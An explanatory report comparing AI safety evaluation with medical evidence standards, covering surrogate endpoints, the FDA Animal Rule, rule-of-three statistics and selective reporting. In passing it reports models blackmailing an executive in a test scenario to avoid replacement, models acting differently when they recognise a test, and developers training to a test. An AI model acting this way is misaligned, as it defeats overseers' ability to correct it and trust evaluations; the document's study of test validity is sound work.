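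The researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, ahead of schedule. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs apparently triggered fatal rhythm disturbances even though they suppressed minor irregular beats.

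CAST's surrogate correlated with death and responded to treatment, but the drugs also affected survival in a way the surrogate did not measure. Similarly, a drug for severe sepsis helped more patients recover from shock within 72 hours but increased deaths, according to *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*. Randomised trials revealed the mistake in both cases because enough patients died for researchers to compare death rates.

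### The Animal Rule

Nobody can run a trial like CAST for anthrax or nerve agents. The closest medical precedent for approving something whose main effect cannot be tested is the Animal Rule, which US regulators have used since 2002 for drugs and vaccines against such threats. According to FDA's *Animal Rule Information*, the rule covers only serious conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. It applies only when exposing volunteers would be unethical, field trials after an accident or attack have not been feasible, and no other approval route is available. The agency lists 19 approvals under the rule.

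A company must then meet four criteria, and McDermott (2025) stresses in *U.S. FDA Regulatory Framework* that all four are required. The table lists them alongside the evidence for tecovirimat, a smallpox drug. Merchlinsky, Albright and colleagues describe the drug's history in detail in *The development and approval of tecoviromat (TPOXX®), the first antiviral against smallpox*.

| What the Animal Rule requires | What the company had for tecovirimat |
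|---|---|
| Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents it | The drug blocks a protein that helps the virus spread between cells, and related viruses share that protein |
| The effect appears in more than one species expected to respond as people would, or in one very well understood model | Macaques with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus |
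| The animal endpoint is clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival | Survival |
| Data from animals and people allow researchers to choose an effective human dose | The lowest drug levels in volunteers' blood were four to eight times those in macaques on an effective dose |

A company that receives approval must also study the product in people if that becomes feasible and ethical, and its application must include a plan for doing so. It must tell patients that the evidence of benefit comes from animals alone. According to McDermott, these two requirements apply to every approval. The FDA can also restrict how doctors use the product if safety requires it.

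The rule accepts animal data in place of human data only to show that a product works. Companies must still use human data to show that it is safe. This makes the rule an awkward precedent for AI, because AI developers mostly use proxies to support safety claims.

### Tecovirimat's evidence from animals

Health authorities declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, so no patients remain. Merchlinsky and colleagues report that monkeys infected with smallpox were a poor substitute. Macaques rarely became ill from the virus. Fewer than half died even when researchers injected 100 million infectious units into a vein. Ten times that amount killed them all, but with forms of the disease that were rare in humans. The researchers therefore switched to a different species and a different virus.

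The main studies of tecovirimat used small groups of animals but found large differences in survival. Across the three macaque studies on the FDA label, 15 of 17 animals survived when treatment began on day four after infection, and none of the 16 given a placebo did. When treatment of macaques began on day six, only three of six survived. In the rabbit study, nine of ten treated animals survived and none of the ten given a placebo did. A separate trial tested the drug's safety in 359 healthy volunteers. The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox in July 2018, and its label carries a warning that survival rates in animals may not predict survival in patients.

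European regulators later approved the drug for mpox, a related disease, on the same kind of evidence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains that studies in infected people had not been possible because the viruses rarely circulated. By contrast, in *TPOXX (tecovirimat)*, the FDA ruled out using the Animal Rule for mpox because the disease was endemic in countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which made human trials ethical and feasible. Trials did prove feasible, although no one ran them until after a worldwide outbreak began in 2022.

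### What happened in people

Two large randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind trials began that autumn. PALM007 treated patients in hospital in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, most of them children. STOMP enrolled adults at 49 sites in seven countries. In the table, a hazard ratio above 1 means lesions resolved faster with the drug.

| | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|
| Type of mpox virus | Clade I, usually more severe | Clade II, usually milder |
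| People randomised | 295 to the drug, 302 to placebo | 275 to the drug, 137 to placebo |
| Skin lesions at entry | Average of 487 | Median of 9 |
| Main result | Lesions resolved after a median of 7 days with the drug, 8 with placebo | 83% had recovered by day 29 with the drug, 84% with placebo |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) |

Tecovirimat didn't speed recovery in either trial. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports no meaningful difference in pain or in how quickly STOMP's patients cleared the virus. Two other placebo-controlled trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, had similar results. A STOMP researcher said scientists had widely expected the drug to work, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. In March 2026 the EMA's medicines committee recommended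 that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox but left the approval for smallpox in place.

That split decision is defensible, mainly because the animal studies measured deaths, while the human trials measured how long skin took to heal. Only five people died in each group of PALM007, so the result is compatible with anything from a cut in mortality of about two thirds to a tripling. Smallpox killed about a third of its victims, so a drug that does not speed healing in mpox could still save many lives in a smallpox epidemic.

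Timing also differed. The macaques got the drug at about the time their rash appeared, while the EMA notes that patients in the trials got it, on average, six to nine days after their first symptoms. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, tested whether timing could explain the different results. They infected 32 macaques with a dose that most would survive without treatment, then randomised them to start the drug on day two, five or nine, or never. Treatment from day two largely prevented lesions, treatment from day five reduced them, and treatment from day nine had very little effect. Healing took equally long in every group, including those the drug clearly helped, so the human trials may have measured an outcome that the drug cannot change.

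SIGA Technologies, which makes the drug, paid for that study and helped to design and analyse it, and the staff who counted lesions knew which animals had been treated. PALM007 also provides evidence against the timing explanation. Patients who started within a week of their first symptoms had a hazard ratio of 1.16 (0.98 to 1.37), not clearly different from the 1.00 (0.71 to 1.40) for those who started later. "Mild mpox" does not describe that trial well either, because 65% of its patients had severe or grave disease by the World Health Organization's lesion count, according to CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*. Drug levels fell below the effective minimum in 35% of those treated, despite the large margin in healthy volunteers, but patients with higher levels did not heal faster.

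If timing is the explanation, the drug may work against smallpox, but for fewer people than the approval suggests. In an outbreak, many patients would probably reach a doctor days after the rash appeared, and would be more like the PALM007 patients than the macaques. The evidence is better for treating people known to have been exposed. Confidence that tecovirimat would help a typical smallpox patient should be lower than it was in 2018, though nobody can say by how much. Timothy Wilkin, a senior STOMP researcher, wrote that PALM007 was a reason for caution about the Animal Rule, and that regulators may need field trials that can start quickly.

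### From an AI test score to harm

The animal studies matched the drug's target well but not the timing of patients' treatment. Similarly, a test of an AI system can measure the right skill under conditions that differ from real use. The table lists the main kinds of AI proxy and the assumption that links each one to harm.

| Proxy | Why a high score might mean harm | How to check the link |
|---|---|---|
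| Knowledge benchmark, such as questions about virology | Attackers fail for lack of knowledge and can get it from the model | Run uplift studies with several models and see whether those with higher scores help people more |
| Simulated attack on a replica network | The replica has the same obstacles as a real target, including staff who respond | Let professional testers use the model against real systems with the owners' permission, and compare |
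| Agent task with an automatic grader | Work that passes the grader would also succeed outside the test | Have experts judge the work without seeing the grade |
| Artificial scenario that tempts the model to deceive or disobey | The model behaves the same way when the situation is real | Compare several models' rates in the scenario with their rates in records of use |

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes the best case for relying on such tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biology benchmarks, compares these benchmarks to test-tube studies of drugs, which provide better evidence than theory alone and cost much less than a trial. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and far less to rerun on each new model, while an uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions. It also concedes that the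 link between scores and potential harm "is poorly understood".

Scores are too high if the answers leaked into the model's training data, and too low if a determined attacker would use better tools, better prompts or extra training. SecureBio adds that a model's usefulness may jump once it passes some threshold, as happened with coding agents, so a small rise in score could bring a large rise in risk.

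### Comparing scores with results in people

Few researchers have measured both a model's benchmark score and what people achieve with it, and they have often found a large gap between the two. For example, models that beat most experts on virology questions didn't produce a clear benefit in the Boston laboratory trial.

In a 2025 study led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, three language models working on their own named a relevant condition in ten written medical cases about 95% of the time. The team then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to get help with the cases from one of these models or to use whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group. Some left out details the model needed, and others did not recognise the right suggestion when they saw it. Neither scores on medical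 exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

Work can also pass an automatic grader and still be unusable. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests for 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Common problems included missing documentation and poor code quality, which those tests don't check. The model is long out of date, and the gap may be smaller for newer models.

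Proxies agree best with real outcomes when the test closely resembles the real task. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 of these, along with 18 real flaws. The systems combined language models with conventional tools, so the result applies to the combination. It is still good evidence that finding planted flaws takes much the same skill as finding real ones.

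Artificial scenarios have the weakest link to real events. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies, where many of them blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in 2026 show that models sometimes act harmfully outside tests, but not whether models that misbehave more often in scenarios also misbehave more often in practice.

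These comparisons are too few to support a general rule, but scores seem to overstate results most when a person has to use the model's answers. If a developer discounts a high score for this reason, the discount can become outdated, because newer models may no longer make the mistakes that held people back. The later analysis of the Boston transcripts found this for several errors.

### Validating a benchmark against uplift studies

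SecureBio suggests using each expensive uplift study to check cheap tests. Researchers would record where participants got stuck and which bad advice misled them, then find or write benchmark tasks that cover the same problems. If models that score higher on those tasks also help people more, developers could use the score to estimate uplift for the next model. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", after the antibody levels that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection.

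This is a sensible plan, but one trial cannot validate a benchmark, and the Boston result cannot even be attributed to a single model. Researchers would need several trials with different models. Benchmarks usually last only a few model generations before the best models score near the maximum, so the trials would have to start while the benchmark was still hard.

Even a strong correlation could fail in the way CAST's surrogate did. Suppose four models scored 40, 55, 70 and 85 on a hacking benchmark, and volunteers using them completed 10%, 14%, 22% and 35% of the steps in a mock attack. The developer then trains the highest-scoring model to refuse questions like those in the benchmark, and its score falls from 85 to 45. From the earlier results, the developer would expect volunteers to complete about 11% of the steps. But if volunteers can get the same help by rewording their questions,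 they may still complete 35%.

The four models differed in ability, which affected both their scores and how much they helped people. The refusal training changed the score but not the ability. A benchmark that predicts uplift across models therefore needs a separate check before a developer can use it to show that a safeguard works.

### Conditions for using an AI proxy

The Animal Rule's conditions for accepting proxies could reasonably be adapted to AI. The first is that a proxy is acceptable only for a question that nobody can test directly, as the FDA insisted for mpox. Under this condition, a developer could not submit a benchmark score in place of an uplift study it had time to run.

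The developer should then write down each step from the model's ability to the harm and state which steps the proxy covers, which corresponds to the rule's requirement for a known mechanism. Where the rule calls for two species, the developer should use at least two kinds of test that are likely to fail for different reasons. Two sets of questions written by the same people would count as one kind. The developer should measure something as close to the harm as possible, which is usually a completed action rather than a correct answer.

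In AI testing, the nearest equivalent to choosing a human dose is matching a real attacker's effort. Testers should give the model at least as much computing time, as many attempts and as good a set of tools as an attacker could have. For tecovirimat, the FDA based the dose on the animal that needed higher drug levels, and still recommended a larger dose than the company had calculated. The low drug levels in sick patients suggest that a generous margin is wise for AI too.

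With AI, the developer should also not have trained the model on the proxy or on close imitations of it. A drug company can't train a virus to respond to its drug, but a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a test. An outside tester could check for such training with tasks that the developer has never seen.

The rule's three obligations carry over fairly easily to AI. A developer that relied on proxies would file a plan for studying the real outcome if that became possible, accept limits on use where needed, and tell users that the evidence came from proxies. The developer should name in the plan who will pay for the study. The US National Institutes of Health sponsored STOMP, and SIGA only supplied the drug. STOMP began within months of the 2022 outbreak but did not stop enrolling until late 2024. Several generations of AI models would have been released and replaced in that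 time.

The conditions should also be stricter when a proxy supports a claim of safety. A patient dying of anthrax has little to lose from trying a drug that may not work, but people living near a water plant gain nothing from a mistaken finding that a model is harmless. A bad result on a poorly validated proxy can therefore reasonably justify restricting a release, but a good result should count in the developer's favour only if the proxy is much better validated. SecureBio makes a similar point about biology, where wrongly ruling out a danger does far more harm than a false alarm.

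### Applying the conditions to the water utility

The developer in the water-utility example has two obvious proxies for an attack. One is its benchmark of software flaws, and the other is a replica of the plant on which the model, with its safeguards off, can attempt a whole attack. The regulator could assess them as follows.

| Condition | Benchmark of software flaws | Attack on a replica |
|---|---|---|
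| No direct test is available | Met only for questions that the trial with volunteers can't answer | The same |
| The steps to harm are known and covered | Covers finding a flaw, but not moving from the office network to the pumps | Covers every technical step, if the replica is faithful |
| The endpoint is close to the harm | No: it counts flaws found | Yes: it records whether the pump settings change |
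| The effort matches an attacker's | Unknown until testers vary the tools and time | Unknown until testers vary the tools and time |
| The developer hasn't trained on the test | Doubtful if the questions are public | Likely, if an outside body built the replica |

The benchmark works as a warning, but no score on it qualifies on its own as evidence of safety. The new model's large gain over its predecessor is a good reason to pay for the replica. The two tests count as different kinds, so they also meet the condition that replaces the two-species requirement.

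The regulator could still draw the wrong conclusion from the replica, as doctors may have done from the macaques about mpox. The replica might run newer software than a small-town plant does, which would make a real attack easier than the test suggests. A real attack could also be harder, because the plant might have an operator who notices an alarm and switches the pumps to manual control, while the replica has none. Engineers from a few utilities could compare the replica with their own plants before the test, at little expense.

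Suppose the model then gets into the office network in most attempts but never reaches the pumps. The regulator should first ask whether it gets further when testers give it ten times the computing budget. If it does, the original test understated what a patient attacker could do, and the result is not yet evidence of safety. If it does not, the developer can offer the failed attacks as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of attacks.

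## Calculating what a clean test result shows

Suppose the developer runs 60 attacks on the replica of the water plant and none of them reaches the pumps. The model's chance of success could still be well above zero. If each attack had a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, there would be a better than even chance that all 60 failed. The regulator can calculate which success rates the result rules out and how much the result should change anyone's mind about the model.

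### The rule of three

Call the chance of harm in one trial p. If the trials are independent, so that knowing one result doesn't help anyone predict the next, the chance of getting through n trials without harm is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any harm rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is therefore the one for which

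(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after n independent trials with no harm, is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this result, called the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

For the 60 failed attacks, the bound is about 5%. A developer needs about three million clean trials to rule out a rate above one harm per million uses. The table shows why such low rates matter for a popular model. The first two rows use the sizes of two public benchmarks that Kaur examined, and the last column assumes ten million uses a day.

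| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 57,000 |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 14,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. Both a very safe model and one that does harm thousands of times a day could produce a clean result on 520 prompts.

### The likelihood ratio

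The likelihood ratio measures how much a clean result should reassure the regulator. It is the probability of a clean result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of a clean result if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds before the test that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

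Kaur's main example is a benchmark of 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such prompts and a safe one to 0.05%. The unsafe model would get through all 520 without a harmful answer 59% of the time, and the safe model 77% of the time, so a clean result is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the safe one. A reviewer who initially put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% would now put it at 44%, a change that barely justifies running the test.

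If both rates were ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 458 prompts would have a ratio of 0.1, and the same reviewer's probability that the model is unsafe would fall from 50% to about 9%. Common harms are easier to exclude because an unsafe model would probably have shown some during the test. When a harm is rare, safe and unsafe models will both usually pass, so a pass does little to distinguish them.

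For a clean result, the number of prompts needed is roughly ln(1/ratio) divided by the difference between the two harm rates. If both rates fall tenfold, so does their difference, and the test has to be ten times as large. Kaur's figures, for a safe model with half the harm rate of the unsafe one, show how quickly the required number of prompts grows as harm rates fall.

| Reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
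|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a clean test result to reduce the odds that the system is unsafe a hundredfold. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A clean result on it could provide that reduction for a harm with a 1% rate but not for one with a 0.1% rate. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit. Within that limit, no clean benchmark result can halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

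These numbers depend on which harm rates the reviewer counts as "safe" and "unsafe". Two models whose rates differ only twofold are hard to tell apart. If the unsafe model's rate were 1% and the safe one's 0.05%, the same 520 clean prompts would cut the odds that the model is unsafe more than a hundredfold. A developer who reports a likelihood ratio should therefore always state the two rates used to calculate it.

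The tenfold example has another weakness. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would pass all 458 prompts only about one time in ten, so a regulator that insisted on a clean result would reject most models at that rate. A sensible rule for common harms has to allow some failures.

### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A developer can also get stronger evidence by using a better test. Suppose a skilled red team breaks an unsafe model's safeguards in 90% of its campaigns and a safe model's in 10%, rates Kaur chose for illustration. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11. According to Kaur, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that single campaign if it again had to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Two failed campaigns would bring the ratio to about 0.012.

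A high success rate against unsafe models doesn't by itself make a test good. If another team succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, one failed campaign would have a ratio of only 0.67. Five failures in a row would give 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. A team that succeeded 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike would provide no evidence when it failed. The attack success rates that developers often report can't distinguish between these three teams.

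To measure how often a red team catches an unsafe model, the team has to test a model known to be unsafe. In the water-utility example, the developer could prepare two copies of the new model, leave a known weakness in the safeguards of one, and give both to red teams without saying which is which. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. It is harder to measure how often a team wrongly flags a safe model, because there may be no model known to be safe. A cautious reviewer can assume that this false-alarm rate is high, which makes the clean result weaker evidence of safety.

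The calculation should count campaigns rather than prompts. A tester who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial. Anthropic's report of thousands of hours spent attacking Fable 5's safeguards is therefore hard to convert into a number of trials, since a thousand hours could be one long campaign or a hundred short, independent ones.

### Airliners and driverless cars

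Engineers encountered the same arithmetic decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the common requirement that a critical airliner system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. An engineer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait but requires the same total number of test hours.

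In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for driverless cars. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the fleet's death rate were the same as human drivers', measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Ordinary crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's crash rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the public began using the cars.

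Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but can't fully adjust for the time of day, and its human figures may leave out crashes that nobody reported. Neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which doesn't sell the cars, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

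Deaths alone are still difficult to assess. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND report, but that figure assumes no deaths. After one death, the same standard would require about 435 million miles, and after two, about 580 million. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June, so at that pace it would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

Rates based on a few events also depend heavily on the choice of comparison. A New York report put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers, and a single incident made up a third of the statistical case, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

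Waymo collected this record after it had decided the cars were ready to drive themselves. In a mailing-list exchange about the RAND report, Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, stressed the difference between showing that a vehicle is safe enough to allow on the roads and showing that one already there has been safe. Most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but regulators certifying a new type must judge whether it will be one of the rare exceptions. A popular AI model could reach three million uses within hours of its release, much faster than any taxi fleet, but the public would already be bearing the risk.

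### What the calculations assume

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and benchmark prompts are seldom independent. Benchmark writers often produce families of similar prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

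This correction matters most for very large tests. A developer can now have one model write three million prompts to test another for rare harms. If the prompts come from 1,000 templates and the correlation is again 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 10,000 independent prompts. The bound is then about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times weaker than the one in a million that three million independent prompts would give. Writing more prompts from the same templates would barely lower the bound, so the developer needs new kinds of prompt.

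Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make the correction. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published with an early model, Claude 2. It reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the document didn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers can't calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

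Easier testing also makes the grader's accuracy more important. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results had become more important. If an automatic grader misses half of all harmful answers at random, three million clean trials support an upper bound of two harmful answers per million instead of one. If it misses every harmful answer in a particular language, the trials provide no bound for that language.

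The calculations also assume that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries, so the sets don't represent ordinary use. Attackers' prompts might be much closer to them, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check. Without some reason to think that the test resembles real use, a clean result gives no upper limit on harm outside the test. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

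Misuse breaks the assumption of random sampling, because attackers look for the prompts that work. A patient attacker may need only an afternoon to find a harmful answer that one random prompt in ten million would produce. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has a capability but can't establish the upper limit of what it can do. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one evaluation. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

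Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse if the testers were better than the attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. Testers have some advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals the model's weights. The claim that tests never show the most a model can do may be too strong for a reviewer who has to weigh probabilities. If testers with better tools and more time than the likely attackers fail repeatedly, that is real evidence about what those attackers could do, though not about what a well-funded government could do or what tools nobody has built yet would make possible.

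Counting campaigns instead of prompts makes the calculation more accurate but leaves a small sample. If ten independent teams all fail, the result rules out only success rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 2% and 100 similar teams attacked after release, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would succeed.

### Prior experience and partial failures

A feasible test of a rare harm changes a reviewer's belief so little that the conclusion depends heavily on what the reviewer believed beforehand. A tenfold reduction in the odds lowers a starting probability of 20% to about 2%, but lowers one of 80% only to about 29%. Littlewood and Strigini describe an engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but is willing to test it for only a thousand. Before the test begins, that engineer essentially has to believe already that the system will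 run that long.

The belief that a new model is safe needs its own evidence, and a good record with earlier products provides less than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next attempt will succeed after n successes in n attempts, if nothing else is known, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer with five safe releases would therefore have a 6 in 7 chance of a safe sixth, and a 14% chance of an unsafe one. The formula probably overestimates the chance of a safe release, because it treats all six releases as alike, and a new model is usually more capable than the earlier ones.

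Tests that find some harmful answers can also be informative, and what they show depends on how common the harm is. The table extends Kaur's example of 520 prompts to such tests. Ratios below 1 favour the safe model, and ratios above 1 favour the unsafe one.

| Harmful answers in 520 prompts | Ratio, 0.1% against 0.05% | Ratio, 1% against 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
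| 2 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.2 |

In the right-hand column, one harmful answer is evidence that the model is safe, because an unsafe model would have produced about five. This reasoning applies only when the question is how often the model gives harmful answers, since one reproducible example still proves that the model can give that answer.

Attacks that get part of the way are also worth recording. Suppose that in 12 of the 60 attacks on the replica, the model got into the plant's control network, one step from the pumps. The upper bound on the overall attack success rate is still about 5%. But only 12 attacks tested the last barrier, so the results can only rule out failure rates above 22% for that barrier. If better tools later allow every attack to reach the control network, the overall bound will rise to 22%.

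Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of attacks would then together miss one in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. Similarly, an unusual prompt that gets past a model's training may well get past its filter too. If a tenth of the prompts that get past the first safeguard also get past the second, the two together miss one attack in 1,000.

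Developers normally repair the failures they find, but each repair brings less improvement than the last. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The frequent faults had shown up early, leaving the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier clean trials don't automatically count for the repaired system. If the 40th attack on the replica had succeeded and the developer had then fixed the safeguard, only the last 20 attacks would have tested the new version, and 20 clean attacks rule out only a success rate above 14%.

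## Checking who ran the test and whether the system recognised it

The regulator's bound, calculated from the 60 attacks on the replica, assumes that the developer reported every attack it ran. If the developer ran 180 attacks on three versions of the model and reported only the results for the version that withstood them, the bound means very little. Medical researchers learned how much selective reporting matters by comparing what drug companies had told regulators with what appeared in journals.

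### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

Ioannidis (2008) noted in *Effectiveness of antidepressants* that researchers had run more than a thousand randomised trials of the drugs. The published reports nearly always claimed a benefit, but journals publish only what authors submit and editors accept. The FDA has a fuller record because a company that wants approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials.

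In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

| The FDA's judgement | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
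| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The articles reported 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The articles overstated the drugs' effect by 32% overall, and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs.

The 22 missing trials are a case of selective publication. The 11 that changed from negative to positive show a subtler kind of selection, among the outcomes within a trial. A trial's planners name a main outcome in advance but usually measure many others, and an article can open with whichever came out best. If a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

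Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully had risen from 11% to 47%, and journals exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much as before. One drug, vilazodone, still had two positive trials in journals and five negative ones that were neither published nor listed in a trial registry.

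Other biases remain even when every trial is published in full. In 2012 a team led by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson reviewed 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcomes, and found that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit (measured as an odds ratio) by 36% on average. Sponsors also choose what to compare their drug with. Stephan Heres and colleagues reported in 2006 that 90% of company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotics favoured the sponsor's own drug, so which of two drugs came out ahead often depended on who had paid for the trial. A sponsor can favour its own drug without faking anything, for example by giving the rival drug at a poor dose.

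### What medicine did about it

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, so that there is a public record of the trial even if its results are never published. A 2007 US law also requires companies to post the results of many trials. The better record of the newer antidepressants fits these changes, although 30 trials of one class of drug can't prove what caused the improvement.

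Besides registering a trial, researchers fix a protocol in advance that states the main outcome and how they will analyse it. The FDA also receives data on individual patients, so its statisticians can redo a company's analysis, and its inspectors visit trial sites to compare the original records with what the company submitted. A sponsor can still choose a weak comparison, but these measures let a reviewer see that it did.

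AI safety testing has no established equivalent of the trial register. A regulator could create one by asking developers to file a list of planned tests before starting them. An inspector could then check the developer's computing logs to see whether the developer had run any tests not on the list. The equivalent of patient-level data would be the full transcripts of the tests.

### The choices open to an AI developer

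A developer with several versions of a model can end up choosing one that scored well by chance. Suppose it has five versions, each of which gives a harmful answer to 5% of prompts, and tests each on 100 different prompts. Any given version has a 12% chance of giving two or fewer harmful answers, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is 47%. If the developer releases that version and reports only its score, readers will think it gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts or fewer, when the true rate is 5%. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts would correct this.

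Outside testers may not see the released version. METR (2026) published its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. Later training can add or remove capabilities.

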